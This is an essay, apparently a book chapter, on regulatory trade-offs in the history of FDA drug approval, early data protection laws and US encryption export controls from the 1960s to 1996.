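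They chose assumptions that would tend to understate the law's effect. British rules had also tightened in 1963, and American firms, which made 38–47% of prescription drug sales in Britain, had fewer new products to sell there, but the method attributes none of the British decline to regulation. The sharp British fall after 1970 also fits their account, since Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971. However, they had only two years of British data from before 1962, which weakens their case. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, Wiggins (1981) later used a longer run of data and also found that regulation had raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs.

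There is therefore good evidence that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, although none of these studies measured anyone's health. But Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the whole fall. If it caused only a third of the shortfall, his estimated loss of $300–400 million shrinks to $100–133 million, not far above his upper limit for the benefit.

### Twenty months at the FDA

The FDA's review times were much easier to measure than the number of missing drugs. At the request of a House science subcommittee, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined all 132 applications submitted in 1975. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) reported that the FDA had approved 69 of them by May 1979, after an average of 20 months. The FDA approved only one within six months, the normal limit under the 1962 law. Drugs that the FDA classed as important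 averaged 21 months, slightly longer than the rest.

At a hearing in June 1979, GAO had to explain why the FDA's average, 34 months, was much longer than GAO's. The FDA had counted everything it approved in the 1978 budget year, including applications that had been waiting for years. GAO's figure is skewed the other way because it leaves out the 63 applications from 1975 that were still unapproved.

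GAO also compared approval times for 14 important drugs. Britain took five months on average, Switzerland 12, Canada 16, Norway 17, the United States 23 and Sweden 28. For the blood-pressure drug prazosin, the FDA took 40 months and Britain took six. The health department objected that the sample was biased towards drugs approved abroad first, and that GAO had compared speed without assessing whether the faster decisions were good ones. GAO replied that it had not set out to judge that.

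British officials said they could approve drugs on less evidence because they monitored them closely after approval. Government doctors followed up about 5% of serious adverse reactions to find out whether the drug was to blame. The United States had six times as many doctors and dentists as Britain, but they reported only about the same number of adverse reactions. If the United States had approved drugs as quickly as Britain without monitoring them as closely, it would have accepted more risk than Britain did.

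GAO's most useful finding was that, in 25 approved applications it examined closely, the chemistry and manufacturing section took 17 months to clear, about nine months longer than the animal and human test results. Factory inspections and laboratory checks took up much of this time. The FDA sent 129 of the 132 applications back for more information, often because its guidelines were vague. One company official said two paragraphs on how to make a drug used to be enough, but that some reviewers now wanted the full procedure. So the government could cut a good part of the delay without accepting weaker proof of effectiveness.

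The FDA set out to review important drugs 25% faster and the others 15% faster. GAO's *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow* found in 1981 that the FDA was processing important drugs 36% faster than a few years earlier. The improvement for drugs in general did not last. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, reported in *Deadly Overcaution* that the average review took more than 32 months by the end of the 1980s.

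By then, Americans were getting most of the same drugs as the British, but later. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States, compared with a four-to-one ratio in the 1960s. But Britain still got 114 drugs first, against 41 for the United States, and the average lag was no shorter in the mid-1980s than it had been five years earlier.

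### Compensating the companies

In the early 1980s Congress kept the standard of proof for new drugs but increased the financial reward for meeting it. A new drug took seven to 13 years and cost $30–50 million to develop, according to GAO's *Federal Drug Development Programs*. Trials cost about the same regardless of how many people have the disease. A company that spends $40 million on a drug has to recover $8 per patient if there are 5 million patients and $800 if there are 50,000.

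The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies developing drugs for rare diseases a tax credit for half the cost of testing them in patients. It also barred the FDA for seven years from approving another company's version of the same drug for the same disease. Congress first limited these benefits to drugs that could not be expected to recover their costs, and in 1984 extended them to drugs for any disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans.

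In 1984 a patent lasted 17 years from the date of grant. Companies usually obtained theirs long before the FDA approved the drug, so part of the term ran out before sales could begin. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 extended the patent by half the time spent on human testing plus all the time spent on FDA review, up to five years. The extended patent could not run more than 14 years past approval. If testing took six years and review two and a half, the formula gave 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 years, which the cap reduced to five. A patent with seven years left at approval would then protect sales for 12 years.

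In exchange, makers of generic copies no longer had to repeat the original trials. They only had to show that their version contained the same drug and that the body absorbed it in the same way. In 1980, GAO had supported ending duplicate trials, partly because they took up reviewers' time.

Neither law made the FDA review drugs faster. Patent restoration compensates the company for the delay but doesn't help the patients who waited. It can also delay cheaper generics for later patients by up to five years.

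### AIDS and the victims of delay

Patients had occasionally put pressure on the FDA before. In the 1970s the Epilepsy Foundation of America got the agency to press a manufacturer to apply for approval of sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that the Swiss had about six years before Americans did. (The company had not applied, so the FDA was not the only cause of that delay.)

AIDS changed the politics because the people harmed by delay knew who they were. They had a diagnosis and knew the names of the drugs in testing, and many expected to die before those drugs were approved. The FDA had also shown that it could move quickly. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, after 19 patients on the placebo and only one on the drug had died. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application.

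On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The main organiser was ACT UP, a group founded in New York the year before. The protesters demanded, among other things, quicker approval, access to drugs still in testing, and an end to trials that gave dying people a placebo. They lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones with messages blaming the agency for their deaths. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket with a message telling people to leave his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS. Police arrested about 175 people, and television crews filmed the protest. Schmidt had complained in 1974 that Congress never investigated a refusal to approve a drug, and the coverage now showed the public some of the people such refusals affected.

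Ten days later the FDA published new rules for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. The protest was not the only cause, because a White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer. Companies normally test a drug for safety in a few people (phase 1), then for signs of benefit in a larger group (phase 2), and then in big trials (phase 3). Under the new rules, FDA staff would meet the company after phase 1 and help it design phase 2 trials that could provide enough evidence for a decision on approval, so that the drug might skip phase 3. The agency could ask for further studies after approval. It justified the rules by saying that people with a deadly disease will generally accept greater risks than people with a mild one.

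### Approval on an indirect sign

Even a well-designed trial is slow if it has to wait for patients to die or fall ill. In October 1991 the FDA approved a second AIDS drug, didanosine, largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Those counts change within weeks. In December 1992 the agency made this a general procedure called accelerated approval.

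The procedure covers drugs that treat serious or life-threatening illnesses and offer something existing treatments do not. The company must show in well-controlled trials that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a cell count or tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If those trials fail, or the company does not pursue them properly, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a shortened hearing. The rule also let the agency approve a risky drug for use only by certain doctors or hospitals, an idea GAO had favoured in 1980.

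In the preamble to the rule, the FDA maintained that the 1962 standard still applied. Companies still needed substantial evidence of an effect, it said, and the remaining doubt was whether that effect would benefit patients. That reading of the law is correct, but the rule changed what happens if nobody finishes the trials. Unfinished trials ordinarily keep a drug off the market, but a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market until the FDA removes it.

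Some activists who had campaigned for faster access to drugs soon had doubts. In 1993 Concorde, a large European trial, reported results for people with HIV who had no symptoms yet. Those who took AZT straight away had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but were no more likely to be alive after three years. The Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had set up in 1992, began to argue that patients were getting drugs without learning whether or when to take them. In 1994 it asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, until a much larger trial was in place. Other AIDS groups were furious, and the FDA approved the drug in December 1995.

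The doubters had found a weakness in the procedure. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has little reason to hurry a trial that could force it to withdraw the drug.

### Fees for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which became law in October 1992, dealt with the shortage of reviewers. Companies would pay a fee for each application, starting at about $100,000 for a full one, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. They would also pay yearly fees for their factories and for the products they already sold. Drug makers had resisted earlier proposals for fees because the money might have replaced what Congress was spending. The Act met this objection by reserving the fees for drug review and allowing the FDA to collect them only if Congress kept up its own funding.

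In return, the agency promised to hire about 600 more staff and to meet deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six months for drugs that promised a major advance. Either an approval or a letter listing what was wrong with the application counted as acting on it. Twelve months was twice the limit in the 1962 law, but the FDA had almost never met that limit. The FDA set out the new goals in letters to Congress, not in the Act itself.

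Congress stated in the law that prompt approval of safe and effective drugs was critical to public health, and that more money for reviewers would help speed approval. It also made the fees expire after five years, so the FDA would have to return regularly to Congress, and to the companies that paid the fees, to keep a large part of its reviewing staff. Reviews had already become faster before the fees could have paid for many new reviewers. The average approval time fell from 33 months in 1987 to 19 in 1992, according to a GAO report covered in Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times*.

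## The first data protection laws, 1970 to 1995

Governments faced the same trade-off over computer files about people, but the harm was harder to see than the burden of preventing it. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, which covered the state's own public offices. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and the US Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974.

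### What the files might do

Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, appointed a committee in 1972 to study computer records about people. Many of its members had run or used such systems, and most felt no urgency about the dangers at first. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. His department published the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in 1973.

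One of its examples was a health data system that told staff whether a patient had ever been treated for an emotional disorder. This information could help staff save a suicidal patient's life, but it could also lead them to commit someone as a suicide risk who had scratched a wrist on a rusty nail and needed only a bandage and a tetanus shot. The committee also mentioned people who had sued over errors in police computers, which nearly always occurred because a local force had failed to report that a stolen car had been recovered or a warrant cancelled.

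Senators were more worried about political surveillance. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina had investigated Army agents who took notes on dissenters and photographed them in churches, classrooms and public meetings. The Senate Committee on Government Operations stated in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) that the Army listed these people on at least four computers by their political beliefs, memberships or place of residence. The files also held irrelevant personal details, including the withdrawal of a militant leader's credit card.

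Participants in these debates wanted to keep using computers. Caspar Weinberger, Richardson's successor, wrote in a foreword to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report that Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, would be impossible to run without them. The government also wanted better records to catch overpayments of welfare. The committee noticed that this made the argument unequal, because officials could often put a figure on the cost of forgoing a system that predicted trouble, while people could discuss the long-term harm of giving organisations more control over behaviour "only speculatively".

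### A permit for every file

The Swedish debate about computers and privacy peaked over the 1970 population and housing census, according to Ilshammar's study of the debate. Sweden then chose the strictest rule. From July 1973, any person, firm or public authority that wanted to keep personal data on a computer had to apply to a new Data Inspection Board. The Board could set conditions on the equipment, how the data were used, who could receive them, how long they could be kept and how people could have mistakes corrected.

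This licence resembled American drug approval because the Board judged each file separately and the applicant had to wait for permission. The Board's workload therefore grew with the number of computer files, even though most were harmless. A payroll or a club's membership list needed permission, just as a register of psychiatric patients did. As computers became cheaper, the system became harder to sustain every year.

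Sweden's parliament cut the system back in 1982. CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge University, notes that the changes exempted files that individuals kept only for their own use. Keepers of most other files only had to notify the Board and pay a fee, but the Board still had to approve sensitive files in advance, such as those on health or crime. Sweden's experience is good evidence against licensing every file, but little evidence against licensing sensitive ones, because the country continued to do so.

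### A code without a licence

The American committee proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice", which Congress would make binding on everyone who kept personal data on computers. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report based it on five principles:

- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the keeper uses it.
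- People must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

None of this required anyone to get permission before starting a file. The committee had considered a federal agency that would register or license every system, but rejected the idea because there were too many systems and they differed too much. The harm a system might do depended as much on its purpose and setting as on the computer. The committee also doubted that the public would support so large an agency, and feared that licensing would be costly and "might uselessly impede desirable applications". It did not object to narrower regulation, for example by agencies that already supervised insurers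 or hospitals.

People would enforce the code mostly by suing, an awkward choice because the committee had just explained why hardly anyone sued over records. A person turned down for a job might never learn that a record was to blame, and could seldom prove enough financial damage to justify hiring a lawyer. (Shavell later listed the same problem as one reason to regulate instead of relying on lawsuits.) To make suing more worthwhile, the committee proposed letting winners collect punitive damages and legal fees, and letting groups of people sue together. It also proposed criminal penalties for violators.

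The committee expected that complying with the code would take more "management attention and psychic energy" than money at most organisations. Its example was the Social Security Administration, which already let people see and correct their earnings records. This showed that a well-run system could include such rights, but it was weak evidence of how much a department store would have to spend to add them to a system designed without them.

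### How private firms dropped out

Ervin's bill, S. 3418, initially covered every government body and private organisation that kept a system of personal information. It also created a federal board with power to investigate violations and order people to stop them. Abraham Ribicoff, who had backed the stronger powers for the FDA as health secretary in 1961, was a co-sponsor.

The hearings lasted three days in June 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations recorded that the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the bill to keep covering both private and government files, because private files could do as much damage. The five largest retail credit companies had files on 54 million people, and one bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million. Businesses replied that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already regulated credit files, and that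 the bill would be prohibitively expensive and customers would pay for it.

Two supporters of privacy law also advised against covering every organization. Richardson said that Congress had not yet gathered precise evidence about private firms. Alan Westin, who had directed a National Academy of Sciences study of databanks, warned against trying to register "many tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". The committee then removed private firms from most of the bill. It did the same for state and local governments, except for some systems tied to federal agencies. The committee said it lacked the time and investigators to prepare a law for the private sector, and asked a new commission to study the question.

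Westin had also given the best argument against waiting. He testified that if Congress put off setting standards, organisations would build large systems that would be extremely costly to alter. The public might then have to choose between interrupting vital services and doing without its rights. His examples were government programmes such as national health insurance, but the warning applied equally to the private systems that the committee left for later.

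Cost objections also defeated a clause that would have stopped businesses and officials from demanding someone's Social Security number unless federal law required it. The committee thought the spread of these numbers was one of the country's most serious privacy problems. But federal departments, banks and state computer managers complained about the expense of reprogramming their machines. The committee had no independent figures to check this against, and deleted the clause by eight votes to one.

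The proposed board lost its power to issue orders and became a commission that could investigate and advise. The committee hoped that agencies would listen to the commission for fear that Congress might give it more power later. On the Senate floor, Muskie proposed that the commission also draft model laws for the states, a proposal he called "a very modest response" to considerable pressure for wider coverage (*Congressional Record*, 1974).

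The House bill covered only federal agencies and had no commission. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) includes a cost estimate from Robert Marik of the president's budget office. He expected agencies to spend $200–300 million a year for four or five years, plus $100 million to get started. This was less than half his office's estimate for earlier drafts. Marik warned that the figures were rough, because nobody knew how many personal data systems the government had or how many people would ask to see their records.

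In the same report, Representative Bella Abzug and nine colleagues objected that the bill allowed no punitive damages and gave no one the job of overseeing it. They thought it naive to expect agencies to aggressively enforce a law that would cost them money and cause them trouble. Computer makers were friendlier to the bill. IBM had taken out an advertisement endorsing four principles of privacy that closely resembled the committee's five but omitted the ban on secret systems.

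The Senate passed its bill on 21 November and the House passed its own on 11 December. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) reports that, with the session about to end, members settled the differences in informal talks instead of a conference committee. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes the Act as passed "in great haste".

The final law kept a commission, but only to study the subject for two years, and required the president's budget office to write guidelines for agencies. People could sue an agency for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000, if it had broken the law intentionally or wilfully. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that people had to prove some actual damage to receive even the minimum. The 1973 committee had proposed strong rights to sue as the alternative to a licensing agency, but Congress enacted neither.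 Creative Computing (1976) reported that Willis Ware, who had chaired that committee, called the Act adequate "as a first whack at the problem".

| | Sweden's Data Act (1973) | The proposed American code (1973) | The Privacy Act (1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone keeping personal data on a computer | Anyone keeping personal data on a computer | Federal agencies |
| Before starting a file | Get the Board's permission | Give public notice | Give public notice |
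| Main enforcement | The Board | Lawsuits with punitive damages, and criminal penalties | Lawsuits for actual damages |

### Trade changes the question

In the late 1970s, West Germany, France and several other European countries passed general data protection laws that, unlike the Privacy Act, covered private firms. A firm could have escaped such a law by moving its computer across the border, so some governments restricted the export of personal data. American companies and officials suspected that these restrictions were also meant to protect European computer firms.

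The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, tried to settle this with its 1980 Guidelines. These expanded the American principles to eight, adding a limit on how much data organisations should collect and a duty to state the purpose in advance. The OECD also urged governments to avoid privacy laws that restricted data flows more than protection required. The Guidelines were not binding, so the United States could accept them without passing a law for private firms.

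In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty called Convention 108 for signature. Each country that ratified it had to put basic data protection rules into its own law. In return, other ratifying countries could not block data transfers to it solely to protect privacy, with some exceptions.

A country without a data protection law had spared its firms the expense of complying with one, but now those firms might lose business because foreigners could not send them data. Britain passed its first Data Protection Act in 1984, partly out of this concern.

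The treaty did not ease data transfers to countries that had not joined. In 1989 Fiat's French subsidiary wanted to send staff records to its parent company in Italy, which had no data protection law. The French regulator allowed the transfer only after the parent company agreed by contract to protect the records. A company operating in many countries might have to repeat this process many times.

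### The 1995 directive

The European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990 as part of its plan for a single European market. Each member state would have to write the directive's requirements into national law. The first draft had separate rules for government and business. The European Parliament asked for changes in March 1992, and that October the Commission published a revised draft that largely merged the two sets of rules and made it easier to exempt routine uses from notification. The EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC on 24 October 1995, after "some five years of discussion" (Öman 2004, *Implementing Data Protection in Law*).

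Article 1 of the 1995 directive requires member states to protect people's fundamental rights, particularly privacy, when anyone processes their personal data. It also forbids member states to restrict the flow of personal data to one another for reasons connected with that protection. Once Italy had a law that met the directive, France could no longer stop Fiat from sending staff records there on privacy grounds. The directive also put pressure on countries outside the Union, which generally had to offer "adequate" protection before they could receive European data.

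An organisation needed a legal ground to use personal data, and consent was one of six. The most flexible ground, "legitimate interests", allowed an organisation to use data without consent if this was necessary for a legitimate interest of its own or of someone receiving the data. This ground did not apply if the interests or fundamental rights of the person the data was about outweighed that interest.

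Suppose a shop keeps a list of customers who have paid with bad cheques. Avoiding fraud is a legitimate interest, and the shop needs to record names and dates for it, but not anyone's religion. The shop's interest probably outweighs the customers' interests if it keeps the list behind the till, but probably not if it tapes the list to the window. The shop makes this judgment itself and can act on it at once. A regulator or court may disagree later, but only if the case comes to its attention.

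Organisations had to notify the national regulator before processing personal data by computer, but governments could exempt much of this processing. They could exempt routine kinds of processing that were unlikely to harm anyone's rights, provided they specified the data, the purpose, the recipients and how long the organisation could keep the data. They could also exempt an organisation that appointed an independent data protection official to keep an internal register. Regulators had to check in advance only the processing that posed specific risks.

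This was close to the compromise Sweden had reached in 1982. In its bill *Personuppgiftslag*, the Swedish Government (1997) proposed replacing the Data Act with a law that largely followed the directive's text.

Direct marketers and banks lobbied hard over the drafts. Marketers rented lists of names from one another, and a rule requiring consent for each transfer would have made those lists much shorter. The final directive let marketers rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, but gave people the right to object, free of charge, to the use of their data for direct marketing.

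American marketers had favoured a similar arrangement in 1974. Their association told the Senate Committee on Government Operations that its members already removed people's names on request. Mailers added that this made lists more profitable by dropping people who were unlikely to buy. The committee noted that only some people knew they could ask. The choice between a right to object and a consent rule matters a great deal when most people do nothing, because a right to object leaves their data in use and a consent rule does not.

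Banks worried about limits on sending data abroad. They also worried about limits on automated decisions, because they used computer scores to decide who could borrow. The directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated profiling. But a bank could still decide on a loan by score alone if it granted the applicant's request or offered safeguards, such as a chance to argue the case.

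The British government opposed much of the proposal, and cost was one of its main objections. In 1994 its Home Office surveyed organisations about the cost of complying and concluded that the directive would be expensive. The Commission funded a study by researchers at Aston and Leiden universities, who examined individual organisations in Britain and the Netherlands and concluded that most would face only small costs.

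Firms answering a survey had to guess what an unfinished law would require, so a firm that expected to ask every customer for consent would give a much higher estimate than one that expected to rely on legitimate interests. Case studies let researchers question such assumptions, but a few case studies can easily miss the firms with the most to change. Neither method could establish how many people would ask to see their records, which Marik had also been unable to predict in 1974.

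Britain abstained when the member governments voted on the directive in 1995. It had three years to put the directive into national law. The directive remained in force until the GDPR replaced it in 2018.

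## Encryption as a controlled export, 1976 to 1996

Data protection laws required organisations to guard their files against misuse. Encryption is one of the best ways to do that, but American export law classed most encryption products as munitions. The rule protected the public by helping intelligence agencies and police read the messages of enemies and criminals. It also held back a technology that protected banks, companies and private people from thieves and spies.

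The conflict hardly arose while governments had nearly all the expertise in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. That year the US government approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method that any company could use. In December 1979 the chairman of a National Security Council subcommittee asked the secretaries of defense and commerce to propose a national policy on cryptography, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. More than 16 years later, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that its committee could not find a clear written statement of such a policy.

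### Keys and key length

A key is a string of ones and zeros that controls how an encryption procedure scrambles data. In a well-designed system, an eavesdropper who knows the whole procedure still has no better way to read the data than trying one key after another.

How long that takes depends on the key length, the number of bits in the key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key, the length DES uses, has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion. The ratio between them is

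2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

The National Research Council reported that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years.

This margin shrinks as computers get faster. Their speed doubled every 18 months at the time. At that rate, each extra key bit adds 18 months of safety, and 16 extra bits add 24 years. An attacker who uses 1,000 machines instead of one cuts that by about 15 years.

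### The munitions list

The State Department kept the Munitions List, and exporting anything on it required a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged whether an encryption product was safe to export. Officials had no deadline and could keep their reasons secret, and no court could review a refusal. The Commerce Department ran a less restrictive list for goods with both civilian and military uses. Most exports on that list needed no prior approval, and officials there had 120 days to decide on the rest. They also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product from another country.

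Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own State Department licence. The government then loosened the rules in steps. It exempted encryption built solely for banking transactions, whatever its strength, and products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. In 1992 it agreed with a software trade association that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's control list if they used one of two named methods. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA allowed 40-bit keys because it could break them. The council pointed out that critics who reasoned this way would distrust any exportable strength, because they would take its approval as proof that it was weak.

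Officials and companies disagreed about how long licensing took. Officials said they approved nearly every application, usually within a few weeks. Companies said they spent months negotiating changes before they applied, and did not apply when officials had hinted at a refusal. Both accounts can be true, because officials counted only from the formal application. (The FDA and its auditors had disagreed about review times partly because they counted different applications.) One company that wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices was still waiting for approval more than a year after its government contacts had promised a "rubber-stamp" approval.

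Some refusals had nothing to do with codebreaking. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

### Weaker products at home

American law did not limit the encryption people could buy and use inside the country. But American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. Writing the second version cost relatively little, but the company also had to market, manufacture and support it for years. Many companies therefore sold everyone the version they could export.

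Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit encryption in American shops. The version on its website had only the weaker encryption allowed for export, because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download version. Microsoft shipped a new version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but only if they knew about the option and made the effort. Another company removed all cryptography from a product, including the identity checks that the rules exempted.

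The controls also applied within the United States. Letting a foreign engineer in California work on encryption code could count as an export, now called a deemed export, but universities could show the same code to foreign students. The National Research Council asked the government to resolve this inconsistency.

### What the government wanted to protect

Senior intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption, though they did not expect to stop it. Most of the traffic they intercepted was unencrypted, so they could search huge volumes of it for the few messages that mattered. Even weak encryption would make this much harder if everyone used it, because they could feasibly break one 40-bit message but not millions to find the interesting ones. Major foreign powers already had their own codes, which the controls could not affect. The controls mattered more for everyone else,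 who would start using encryption only when it came built into ordinary software.

Police also worried that encryption could make wiretaps useless. Federal law had allowed them to tap telephones with a court order since 1968.

The government also argued that it could not make its best case in public. Bobby Inman, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, wrote in 1982 that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself. The National Research Council gives the example of a 1986 bombing that killed an American soldier at a Berlin disco. After the press reported that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about the attack, Libya changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss company. Inman's concern was therefore real, but the secrecy meant that exporters had to justify a sale without knowing the case against it.

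### Clipper and key recovery

When Bill Clinton took office in 1993, his officials saw three choices: let strong encryption spread, promote weak encryption, or promote strong encryption with a spare key that the state could obtain. They chose the spare key, an arrangement called key escrow or, later, key recovery. In April 1993 they announced the Clipper chip, for use in secure telephones. The National Research Council describes how it worked:

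1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent secret key. It split that key into two parts and deposited one with an office in the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury.
2. Each call used its own 80-bit key. The chip encrypted this key with its permanent key and transmitted the result, with the serial number, alongside the conversation.
3. Police who had a court order for a wiretap read the serial number and asked both offices for their parts.
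4. The two parts together unlocked the key to the call.

The chip's encryption was far stronger than DES against anyone except the government, because its 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possibilities as DES's 56-bit key. Nobody outside the government had to use it, however, and people with the most to hide had good reason to choose something else. Officials admitted that escrow would not catch every criminal, but they hoped it would become common enough to shrink the market for telephones without it. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones, and some of those models did not contain the chip.

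Clipper also created new risks. Anyone who stole or misused the deposited keys could listen in, and only a few experts with security clearances could test the encryption method, because it was secret.

In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell of Washington state proposed moving all mass-market encryption software to the Commerce list. Her bill failed, but it led the administration to promise a study of the international market. In August 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys under the milder rules if an approved agent held a copy of the keys. Under the draft conditions, the encryption would not work until the user had deposited that copy.

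### A committee with access to the secrets

In a defence bill in November 1993, Congress told the Pentagon to commission an independent study from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and to have the NSA cooperate fully. Kenneth Dam, a law professor, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official; Martin Hellman, who had co-invented public-key cryptography in 1976; Raymond Ozzie, who had testified to Congress for the software industry against the controls; and Willis Ware, who had chaired the 1973 committee on computer records.

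Thirteen of the 16 committee members had full security clearances and received classified briefings. They agreed that secrets could matter to a particular decision, such as how to treat a certain country, but that the public could debate the general direction of policy without them. The National Research Council published no secret version of the study. The finding weakened the officials' standard reply to critics, that anyone who knew the secrets would agree with the policy. Outsiders still had to trust the 13, who could not be certain that the agencies had told them everything. But the agencies had good reason to show the committee their strongest evidence, and some members had been suspicious of the government from the start.

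The committee unanimously concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It accepted that encryption would hamper some investigations and intelligence work. But encryption also prevents crimes, such as the theft of trade secrets, and helps protect banks, power grids and air traffic control. The committee therefore thought it misleading to treat the dispute as one of privacy against security.

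### Products and knowledge

Critics said the controls were useless because encryption was already available everywhere. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Supporters replied that hardly anyone abroad was using encryption, so the controls must be working.

The National Research Council thought that each side was partly right. Controls could not contain knowledge, which travels in books and in people's heads, but they could slow the spread of working products, which are harder to come by. The committee read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious flaws in many of them, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened files protected by four of eight popular programs in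 under two hours. But customers mostly wanted encryption built into software they already used, and the study that followed Cantwell's bill had found no foreign general-purpose software that offered it. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so restricting them was bound to slow the use of encryption.

It was hard to tell how much the export controls reduced the use of encryption abroad. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where it was legal, so the controls could not be the only reason it was rare elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the controls also weakened products sold in the United States.

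### Lost sales

The industry's estimates of its losses varied widely. One trade association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993. Another said $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. A group of computer makers predicted that by 2000 losses could reach $3–6 billion a year for encryption products, plus $30–60 billion for the computer systems sold with them.

These figures differ so much partly because nobody had agreed on what counted as a lost sale. Suppose a foreign bank buys a $1 million computer system from a German firm. The American bidder could offer only 40-bit encryption, but it also charged more. If the bank doesn't explain its choice, the American firm can't be sure whether it lost the sale because of the export controls or the price. If the controls were the reason, the loss could be counted as the full $1 million or as just the few thousand dollars' worth of encryption in the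 system. And if the bank never invited an American firm to bid, no one in the United States would know about the sale.

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it considered significant but not decisive, and expected that figure to grow. It worried more that a sale lost in 1996 could mean a customer lost for many years, because switching is expensive once a company has installed one supplier's software throughout its offices. The council's committee published no estimate of the intelligence that the controls had saved, so there was no usable figure for either side of the trade-off.

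### Relax, but do not abolish

The National Research Council's committee advised the government to relax the controls gradually. It recommended that products with 56-bit DES be easy to export if the maker gave the government full technical details in confidence, and that the limit rise as computers improved. Approved foreign companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over readable data on a lawful request. The committee also suggested deadlines. If the NSA had approved a licence, it would be granted automatically unless the State Department refused it within 14 days.

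The committee rejected abolishing export controls immediately because codes have critical military uses for which there are few substitutes. Keeping some controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adapt and let the government see the effect of each step before taking the next. This caution made sense because the change would be hard to reverse. However, the committee was too optimistic in expecting DES, with its 56-bit keys, to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

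The committee wanted the government to try key escrow on its own communications before promoting it to anyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, and users could evade it by encrypting a message before the escrow product did. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files in case an employee lost a key or left. The police most wanted to listen to telephone calls, but businesses had little use for a spare key to a call that had ended.

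### The December 1996 rule

The administration adopted the 56-bit key length the committee had recommended but added conditions it had not asked for. On 15 November 1996, Clinton ordered that all encryption products, except those designed for military use, be moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) set out the details on 30 December.

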